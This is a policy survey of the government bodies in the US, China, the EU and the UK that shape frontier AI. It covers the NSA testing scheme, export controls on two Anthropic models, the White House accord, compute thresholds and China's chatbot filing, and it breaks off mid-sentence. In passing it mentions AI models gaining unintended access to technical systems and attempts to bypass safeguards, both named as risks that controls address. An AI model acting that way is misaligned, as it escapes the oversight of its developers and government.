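# Government bodies positioned to shape advanced AI in the United States, China, the EU and the UK

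## Four governments and the powers that reach advanced AI

Dozens of public bodies in the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom have some say in how companies build, test, sell and release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Few began as AI agencies. An export licensing office, a signals-intelligence agency, an internet censor and a consumer-protection commission have a say because they already had legal powers over chips, computer networks, online content or unfair trade.

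A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, able to write software, analyse documents and hold a conversation without separate training for each job. To make one, a developer runs trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through a program with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and corrects them along the way. Few companies attempt this because it takes many thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and scarce engineers. On 3 December 2026, US officials met signatories of a voluntary White House accord on AI. The companies present were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia (whose main business is chips), OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). China has its own developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Europe has fewer, and officials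 in Brussels and London mostly deal with companies headquartered in another country.

### Eight kinds of power

Governments have eight main kinds of power over advanced AI: binding rules, access for testing, export licences, purchasing, research money, security and intelligence work, prosecution, and legislation.

A binding rule sets a duty for developers and lets a government office punish breaches. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models, has been able to fine providers and require them to withdraw a model, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Access for testing is weaker when it depends on developers' agreement, as it does for CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre. CAISSI's full name contains "Super Intelligence" because the Trump administration now uses that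 phrase for AI in general. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive technology. For years its AI work concerned chips and the machines that make them. Then on 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had directed it to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to sort its users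 by nationality.

A government that buys AI can write conditions into the contract. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation of AI at the procurement stage. Research funding works more slowly, through grants and public supercomputers that outside scientists could not otherwise afford. Security and intelligence agencies study foreign models, defend networks and respond to attacks, and they keep much of what they learn secret. Prosecutors mostly act after harm has occurred. Legislatures can create or remove any of the other powers, though usually not quickly.

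### Four questions to ask of any body

An agency's influence is better judged by what it can compel, what information it can obtain, what it can withhold, and who can overrule it than by its title.

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Director makes this decision using a classified benchmark of the models' cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

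- The NSA can compel nothing under this scheme, since the order disclaims any mandatory licence or clearance.
- It may see a great deal. Its deputy director wants access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported, though he did not name the companies taking part.
- It has little to withhold on its own, beyond the designation itself. The government as a whole does help to choose which trusted partners get a covered model early.
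- The president can overrule it by changing the order, and Congress can do so by statute.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse an export licence and penalise a company that ships without one, but it has no general right to inspect a model. The administration can also reverse the bureau's policy. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

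How voluntary the NSA scheme is in practice is disputed. The order's disclaimer about licensing covers only the section that creates the scheme, and a later section preserves every agency's existing legal authority. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export law against Anthropic. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Outsiders cannot check this against the text because the administration finalised the framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covers. Under the published order, a developer can decline testing without breaking any rule, but doing so would disappoint a government that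 also licenses its exports and buys its products. That is probably enough pressure to make most companies agree to testing.

### Authority, capacity and access

Legal authority is permission to act, technical capacity is the staff, computers and secure rooms needed to act well, and political access is the ability to get a decision from the people in charge. An agency can have one of these and lack the others. The best evidence comes from *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government*, a June 2026 survey by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

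The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and the June order gave it several more responsibilities. Horizon found that CISA was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff within a year. CAISI, by contrast, had agreements with the frontier developers and experience testing their models, but the order gave its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role.

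The Treasury had done little on AI policy before Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. The order then assigned his department to co-lead the model-testing framework and to lead a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The order gives Vice President JD Vance's office no task, but he and Bessent had questioned the chief executives of AI companies about security in April.

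A body with access to the president can influence companies even without legal powers, at least while the companies want to stay on good terms with the government. At the meeting of 3 December the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the month, CNA reported. No statute requires this. The president's Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy, reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Such influence can disappear when personnel change, so the legal basis of each body still matters.

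### How each system builds authority

In the United States, an agency needs a statute passed by Congress before it can impose a duty on a private company. The president can direct agencies by executive order in how they use their existing powers, but a successor can cancel the order. The Biden administration issued an AI order in 2023, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025, as the Hoover Institution notes. As of 2 December 2026, Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Meanwhile, the states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 out of 1,134 bills, according to a trade association's count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump wants to override many of these laws, but the main federal attempts have been an executive order,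 a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Their majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count, fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. A law that required approval before release would also face a court challenge under the First Amendment's protection of speech.

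China's Communist Party places its own central commissions above the government's ministries. Senior leaders set priorities in the commissions, and the ministries turn these into rules, budgets and permissions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of public-facing AI services, also serves as the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The CAC can issue AI rules as departmental measures, often jointly with other ministries, without going through the National People's Congress. Companies can contest administrative penalties in court but have no realistic way to contest a commission's decision, so in practice bodies such as the CAC answer to people higher in the party.

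The European Union divides the work between EU institutions and 27 member states. The Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers adopt it, and a regulation such as the AI Act then binds companies directly in every member state. The EU's courts can annul the Commission's decisions. Enforcement is less uniform, with the AI Office supervising general-purpose models and national authorities handling most other AI systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly notified the Commission of their single contact points, which were due in August 2025. Member states remain responsible for national security, and some are building their own expertise. Germany's National Security Council, for example, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI security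 institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

In the United Kingdom, ministers run departments and answer to Parliament, which can pass or repeal any statute. Arm's-length bodies handle much of the day-to-day regulation. They include Ofcom, which covers communications and online safety, and the Competition and Markets Authority. Ministers appoint the leaders of these bodies and can set broad priorities, but do not normally decide individual cases. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, instead sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory power of its own, so it depends on developers' consent, and a minister could close or redirect it without a vote in Parliament.

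### Compute thresholds, with a worked example

Any rule for frontier models has to specify which models it covers. The most common method is to count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, even official documents often confuse this total with a speed.

A rough formula gives the figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

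The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections takes about four operations more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula agrees with the Commission's figures. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the Commission gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A second example equates 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 16,000 H100s about 53 days, not counting failed runs and experiments. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, a real model of this size, Digital Magazin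 gives an Austrian regulator's estimate of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. California's frontier law, which requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, starts at 10²⁶. The model in the example exceeds the EU threshold but not California's. With the same number of parameters, it would reach the EU threshold at a little over 4 trillion training tokens and California's at about 42 trillion. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, also uses 10²⁶.

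Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, but compute is a crude measure of danger. Digital Magazin objects that an efficient model below the threshold could have more dangerous capabilities than a wasteful one just above it. The EU's drafters left some room for this by letting a provider contest the presumption and letting the Commission designate other models, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The NSA's benchmark measures capability directly, but it requires a model to test, and the public cannot see its threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers rather than models. China's main procedure is based on use. A provider files a service with the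 CAC and undergoes assessment before offering it to the public, whatever the model's size.

The table lists the main bodies in each government by the power they hold.

| Power | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National direction | White House; Super Intelligence Force | Party central commissions; State Council | Commission; Council | Prime Minister; Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
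| Binding rules on developers | State agencies, chiefly in California and New York | CAC, with other ministries | AI Office | No frontier-model regulator; Ofcom and others under general laws |
| Model testing | CAISSI and NSA (voluntary) | CAC, through filing | AI Office (can require access) | UK AISI (voluntary) |
| Export licences | BIS | Ministry of Commerce | Member states, under EU rules | Department for Business and Trade |
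| Purchasing | Department of War; General Services Administration | Military and state buyers | Member states | Ministry of Defence |
| Research money and computing | Department of Energy; National Science Foundation | Ministry of Science and Technology | Commission; EuroHPC | UK Research and Innovation |
| Security and incidents | CISA; NSA; FBI | CAC; Ministry of Public Security | National cyber agencies; ENISA | National Cyber Security Centre |
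| Prosecution and general regulation | Justice Department; Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general | Procuratorates; market regulator | National authorities; Commission | Prosecutors; Competition and Markets Authority |
| Legislation | Congress; state legislatures | National People's Congress | Parliament and Council | Parliament |

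## The offices that set national AI direction

In the United States, the president and a few people close to him set priorities for the agencies with powers over AI and decide between agencies that claim the same job. The Communist Party leadership does this in China, the commissioners and national ministers in the EU, and the prime minister and the Treasury in the UK. They usually act through executive orders, State Council opinions, legislative proposals and spending settlements. Few of these put a duty directly on a developer, but they determine which agency gets the task, the money and the staff.

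### The White House offices

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, is probably the closest thing the US government has to a referee on AI. According to Horizon, she joined the meetings with Anthropic and Treasury Secretary Bessent about Mythos, and reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach that Trump adopted in June. The June order and its companion national security memorandum, NSPM-11, both name the chief of staff in several of their main tasks. No statute gives a chief of staff power over agencies, so her influence depends on the president's trust.

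The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in 2021, reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order. Other agencies must consult the office at nearly every step, including when they write binding cyber-defence directives. It has only a few dozen staff, and Horizon noted in June that some of its AI specialists had recently left.

Michael Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). He has a say in the classified benchmark that the NSA uses to identify covered frontier models, and he co-leads a "compute roadmap", a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power to run advanced AI. OSTP advises and convenes but cannot order agencies to act.

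The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has stronger tools because it assembles the president's budget and reviews important regulations before agencies issue them, so it can delay or reshape another department's plans. Under the June order, it checks whether existing federal grants can pay for AI systems that find software vulnerabilities. Under NSPM-11, it co-leads the compute roadmap and the policy on AI in classified and military systems.

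Disputes between the diplomats, the military and the intelligence agencies normally go to the National Security Council (NSC), through increasingly senior committees, up to cabinet members and the president. On AI, though, the council has been less central than its history would suggest. Horizon reports that the council's cyber staff were not central to drafting the June order, which gives the council no role. Marco Rubio, who is both Secretary of State and acting National Security Advisor, still reviews several products that NSPM-11 calls for, including a joint AI security strategy.

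Treasury Secretary Bessent became involved more recently. He called Mythos's capabilities a "step function change" and reportedly pressed for faster action on risks to critical infrastructure well beyond banking. The Treasury is still building the expertise for this work. Its AI Transformation Office, created in 2025, mostly handles the department's own use of AI, while a separate office works with banks on cybersecurity. Horizon could not say which office would lead the new work.

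The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology includes people from outside government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first "AI czar", co-chairs it, and its members include the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The council can only advise, but Sacks reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the June order. Huang advises the president while the administration decides whether Nvidia may sell its chips to China.

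### The Super Intelligence Force

With so many offices involved, Trump turned on 4 October to a single coordinating group, the Super Intelligence Force (SIF). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The White House has not released detailed information about the force, so most of what outsiders know comes from press accounts of its charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs:

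- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices
- Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Department of War
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency

Vice President Vance and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, are members. Bessent is also a member, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

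Clayton is a corporate lawyer with no background in AI research. He spent more than two decades at Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped establish its cybersecurity practice, and then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He became Director of National Intelligence only on 3 August 2026. That job already gave him a role in AI policy, because NSPM-11 makes the Director the lead for setting priorities in intelligence work on foreign AI. His appointment came while US intelligence agencies were seeking a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

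The president created the force by announcement rather than by statute, so it cannot fine a company, demand its records or stop a release. It has to work through agencies that can. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate a developer, and Michael has a large research budget. Kupor's role is less obvious but may matter as much, since most of these offices are short of people who understand the models. The June order directed OPM to expand cybersecurity hiring, and NSPM-11 directed it to build an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of vetted outside experts the government can call on. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force as its main point of contact with the SIF, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

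The SIF's first assignment is a report to Trump and Wiles, due within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. The charter allows an extension, according to *The Task Force Is Real* (The White Rabbit Report, 2026), a newsletter article that cites Politico's copy. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. Hindustan Times adds that the force will look at biosecurity and at risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply.

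One item in the charter could lead to a binding rule. The force will examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards. It will also look for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, as summarised in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The president could order agencies to share incident reports among themselves as soon as he reads the recommendations. A general reporting duty on private laboratories would almost certainly need an act of Congress, and Democrats will control both chambers by the time the report is due.

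Some members of Congress are already sceptical. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorisation, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Trahan's complaint is hard to answer, because the next president could disband the force as easily as Trump created it. Gottheimer's question remains open because the force has not yet reported.

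### A new official word for AI

Five days before he announced the force, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the order applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law" and leaves existing regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. The State Department then extended the wording to emails, speeches and official titles, but preserved legal language and historical records, according to an internal cable reported in DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026).

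The order gives no agency new power over a developer. Its main legal consequence, if it has one, will come from the president's science adviser, who had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative language defining "SI". Federal law already defines artificial intelligence, and other provisions rely on that definition. If Congress widened or narrowed it, the reach of those provisions could change. Until Congress changes the definition, "SI" covers everything that "AI" covered, including systems far simpler than frontier models.

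The word may cause some confusion, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human ability in nearly every field. A federal document can now use almost the same word for a chatbot on a benefits website. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

### The White House Accord

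Also on 29 September, six technology executives joined Trump in signing a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Financial Express' *Trump renames AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Huang. They committed their companies to four layers of control:

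1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking into or otherwise gaining unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
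4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the internal teams and the auditors, and receives their reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. That could expose them to antitrust claims, since competitors who agree on how to develop a product may also be agreeing to compete less. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

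The four layers closely resemble public companies' controls on financial reporting, which include internal checks, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee. This may appeal to Clayton, who has said he expects AI governance to grow out of dialogue and has pointed to the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve. But federal law requires the financial audits, and a regulator inspects the auditors. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and the findings go to its own board. The four layers do not require companies to show the findings to the government or the public.

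Nobody can enforce the accord directly. Trump called it "morally binding" but acknowledged that it had no legal force. *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'* (Goel, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're going to police themselves." The FTC could enforce the commitments indirectly by bringing a deception case against a company that falsely told customers it had the promised controls, and the commission's chairman is now a vice chair of the SIF. The White House can also call the signatories back and press them, as it did over auditors on 3 December. The accord's text allows that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law, so it could serve as a first draft of a statute.

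President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, but they never became a federal requirement. The new accord is more specific about who inside a company must check what, but a signatory that refused an audit because it seemed too slow or too revealing would face no penalty beyond embarrassment and the White House's anger.

### China: from party priority to ministry work

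The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior leaders under Xi Jinping, sits above the party's central commissions and sets the party's overall policy direction. It has held study sessions on AI, most prominently in October 2018 and April 2025. At these sessions, a specialist lectures the members and Xi gives a speech. Officials across the country then read the published summary for guidance.

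The Chinese Communist Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 to direct research strategy. The Ministry of Science and Technology does the commission's daily work, much as the Cyberspace Administration of China does for the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. These commissions can settle disputes between ministries because their leaders outrank the ministers. They publish little about their meetings, so outsiders often learn of a decision only when a ministry acts on it.

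The State Council, led by the premier, is China's cabinet. Its "opinions" serve as instructions to ministries and provinces, though they read like policy essays. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, drafts the five-year plans, approves large investment projects and coordinates programmes across ministries.

The "AI Plus" initiative, a campaign to spread AI through the whole economy, shows how these bodies fit together:

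1. In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced the initiative in his annual report to the National People's Congress, the legislature.
2. In August 2025 the State Council issued detailed opinions. They named six fields, among them science, industry and public services, and set a target for the use of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. They gave the NDRC the job of coordination.
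3. Ministries then wrote plans for their own sectors. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration published one for energy in September 2025. In January 2026 the industry ministry and seven other bodies published one for manufacturing, with a goal of 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027.
4. The initiative also went into the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the plan in October 2025, the State Council's planners turned them into a full text, and the legislature approved it in March 2026.

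Chinese provincial officials offer subsidies and cheap computing to local firms, partly because their promotion depends on meeting national goals. A governor who ignores a five-year plan puts their own career at risk, whereas an American agency can put off a president's priority until the president leaves office.

This system is better at producing activity than at showing whether the activity was useful. The 70% target does not make clear what counts as using an AI agent, so ministries and provinces have a strong incentive to count generously. The target also concerns adoption, so it affects how Chinese developers build or test their strongest models only indirectly, and less than the CAC's rules do.

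### The EU: proposals and national consent

In most fields, only the European Commission can propose European Union laws. Its digital department, DG CONNECT, drafts the proposals on AI and contains the AI Office. Other departments comment on a draft before it leaves the Commission, and they often object. The industry department may want lighter obligations, for example, while the justice department wants stronger protection of rights. If officials cannot agree, the commissioners' private offices negotiate, and as a last resort the 27 commissioners can vote by simple majority.

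National governments in the EU can influence AI policy through their ministers' votes in the Council and through the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one representative from each member state. The board advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the AI Act consistently, but it cannot give orders to developers or overrule the AI Office.

Member states have more control when the Commission fills in the details of the AI Act. For many implementing rules, a committee of national officials can block the Commission by a qualified majority, a weighted vote that takes account of population. Either the Council or the Parliament can block the Commission's changes to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk by objecting within a set period. The Commission can therefore act quickly only while most governments agree with it or at least do not object.

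### The UK: a small department and a powerful treasury

British prime ministers can rearrange departments without new legislation. Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023, and it now writes national AI policy, oversees the UK AI Security Institute and works with regulators that have their own statutes. Disagreements with other departments go to cabinet committees, and the prime minister decides any that the committees cannot settle.

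In January 2025 the UK government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote at DSIT's request. It made 50 recommendations on computing, data, skills and public-sector use, and the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, personally backed it. His support mattered because many recommendations needed action from departments that DSIT could not command, including those responsible for energy, health and planning.

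The Treasury can undo a priority by declining to fund it. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying no money had been set aside for them. By June 2025 the scientific case had changed little, but with the Treasury's support the government committed up to £750 million to a supercomputer there.

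Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but no such law has followed. DSIT is responsible both for attracting AI companies to Britain and for any bill that would regulate them. Having both roles makes it easy to delay a bill, even if ministers see no conflict between them.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, also need a way to communicate, particularly if an AI system causes damage across a border and each side suspects the other. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. It calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and presents this as a term both sides agreed to. In a statement a day later, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though it also said it valued the US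 government's use of the new phrase.

The next exchange was due by November, according to the announcements. It is unclear whether officials met by then, or which offices would answer a call on the incident channel. Rubio is a likely candidate to be responsible for the channel on the American side, since he holds both the diplomatic and the national security posts. Separately, the State Department's formal AI task under NSPM-11 is to help write a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI. At an earlier AI dialogue between the two governments, in Geneva in May 2024, officials from the NSC and the State Department led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led China's, with several other Chinese agencies present. That meeting produced no joint agreement.

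Trump has also cast doubt on how much he wants from the talks. Cybernews reported that on 29 September, days after the announcement, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. An incident channel could still work, because rivals can warn each other about an accident without agreeing on rules. Joint standards for testing or release would be much harder to agree on.

### Weight and technical judgement

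Supporters of central coordination argue that AI is neglected when every agency treats it as a side issue, and that only someone close to the president or premier can make busy departments act. Events in the US in 2026 partly support this. Trump signed the June order within months of Anthropic announcing Mythos, and departments with little history in AI policy took on large tasks. But this happened before the SIF existed. The agencies acted because a few senior people were paying attention, and a new task force does not guarantee that this attention will last.

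The opposing worry is that people with political or commercial interests will decide technical questions. The June order largely passed over the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, despite its experience. Horizon attributed the uncertainty about the centre's future to "political dynamics". OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. The NSA is also a technically defensible choice, because it has deep cyber expertise and the secure facilities that a classified benchmark requires. The evidence suggests that politics affected who does the testing, but it does not show that anyone in the White House has altered a test result.

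Some political control is proper, because deciding how much risk to accept from a useful model, or how much delay to impose on a company, is a choice about values for which elected leaders should answer. But measuring what the model can do is useful only if the people doing it have no reason to fear reporting an unwelcome result. The SIF's membership does little to separate this technical work from political decisions. Its leaders come from intelligence, consumer protection, defence research and personnel management, and none of them runs the civilian testing centre. If the force publishes the technical evidence alongside its recommendations in February, outside experts will at least be able to check the recommendations against the evidence.

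The EU's AI Act partly separates expert warnings from political control. It provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous general-purpose model without first asking the commissioners. The Commission still decides how to respond.

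## China's internet regulator and the filing of AI models

Of the four governments, only China's requires a company to pass an official assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs this procedure, which English-language writers usually call filing. The Chinese word, *beian*, means putting something on record. In other fields it often amounts to notifying an office, but for public chatbots it works much more like a licence.

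### From policing websites to regulating AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began in 2011 as a State Council office for coordinating control of online content. In 2014 the State Council gave it authority over internet content nationwide, and it became the working office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, also made it responsible for coordinating network security. By the time Chinese leaders became worried about recommendation feeds, deepfakes and chatbots, the CAC had legal powers, an office in every province and long experience ordering platforms to remove content.

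China's internet regulator regulated AI one technology at a time. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, voices, images and video) followed in January 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey. The Interim Measures on generative AI services, the basis for filing chatbots, came into force in August 2023.

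Six other bodies signed the Interim Measures with the CAC, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Public Security and the NDRC, the planning ministry. The CAC needs them because it does not control the police, telecoms licences or industrial policy. MIIT licenses internet companies and wants the industry to grow. The Ministry of Public Security investigates cybercrime and inspects companies' network security. The CAC's draft of April 2023 had required generated content to be "true and accurate". The signed version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, which now matters a great deal for frontier models.

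### Taking a chatbot through filing

A provider must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase comes from older rules on forums, livestreams and group chats, but officials apply it to nearly any chatbot open to the public. A new chatbot normally goes through five steps:

1. The developer tests its own model and training data, or pays an outside evaluator to do so, and writes a safety assessment report.
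2. It applies to the cyberspace office of its province. The package usually includes the report, the user agreement, the instructions given to data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, along with accounts through which officials can try the model.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, puts its own questions to the model and often sends the developer away to fix things. In Beijing, which had filed 216 models by February, officials have cut the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).
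4. The central CAC reviews the application, may test the model again, and decides whether to add the service to the national list.
5. The provider opens the service and displays the model's name and filing number.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local office instead of repeating the national procedure.

By the end of October 2026, the national list held 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at the end of 2025 at 748 and 435. The CAC therefore added 497 services in ten months, more than the 446 it added in all of 2025. These are counts of services, not of models or developers. Foreign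 companies also file. The seven on-phone AI services that the CAC announced in July included Apple's and Samsung's, according to Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*. The CAC publishes the names of services that pass but not of those that fail, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate.

After approval, a provider must still monitor what users type and what the model produces, handle complaints, and reassess the model after an important update. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a breach or if the breach is serious. They also look for services that never filed. The first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse targeted unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, and in Shanghai alone platforms took down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules. The first phase of the 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products nationwide,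 according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. Given these numbers, most of the targets were presumably small apps rather than leading developers' models.

### The algorithm registry

A chatbot usually also needs an entry in the algorithm registry, which is a separate procedure. The registry dates from the 2022 rules and covers five types of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results, or make scheduling decisions, such as which courier gets which order. The deep synthesis rules extended it to companies that supply the technology to others.

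To register an algorithm, the provider describes what it does and submits a self-assessment. The 2022 rules give the provider ten working days after launch to do so. A chatbot's filing comes before launch and includes tests of the model itself. Older English-language articles often treat the algorithm and chatbot lists as one, which makes the algorithm registry look like a safety test for large models.

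### What the tests measure

The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a full translation by a Georgetown University research centre, shows that the standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from inciting subversion and separatism to promoting terrorism, violence and pornography
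- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breach of privacy
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive uses such as medicine

The developer has to build a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week. It also needs three banks of test questions, which it updates every month. An evaluator then draws random samples:

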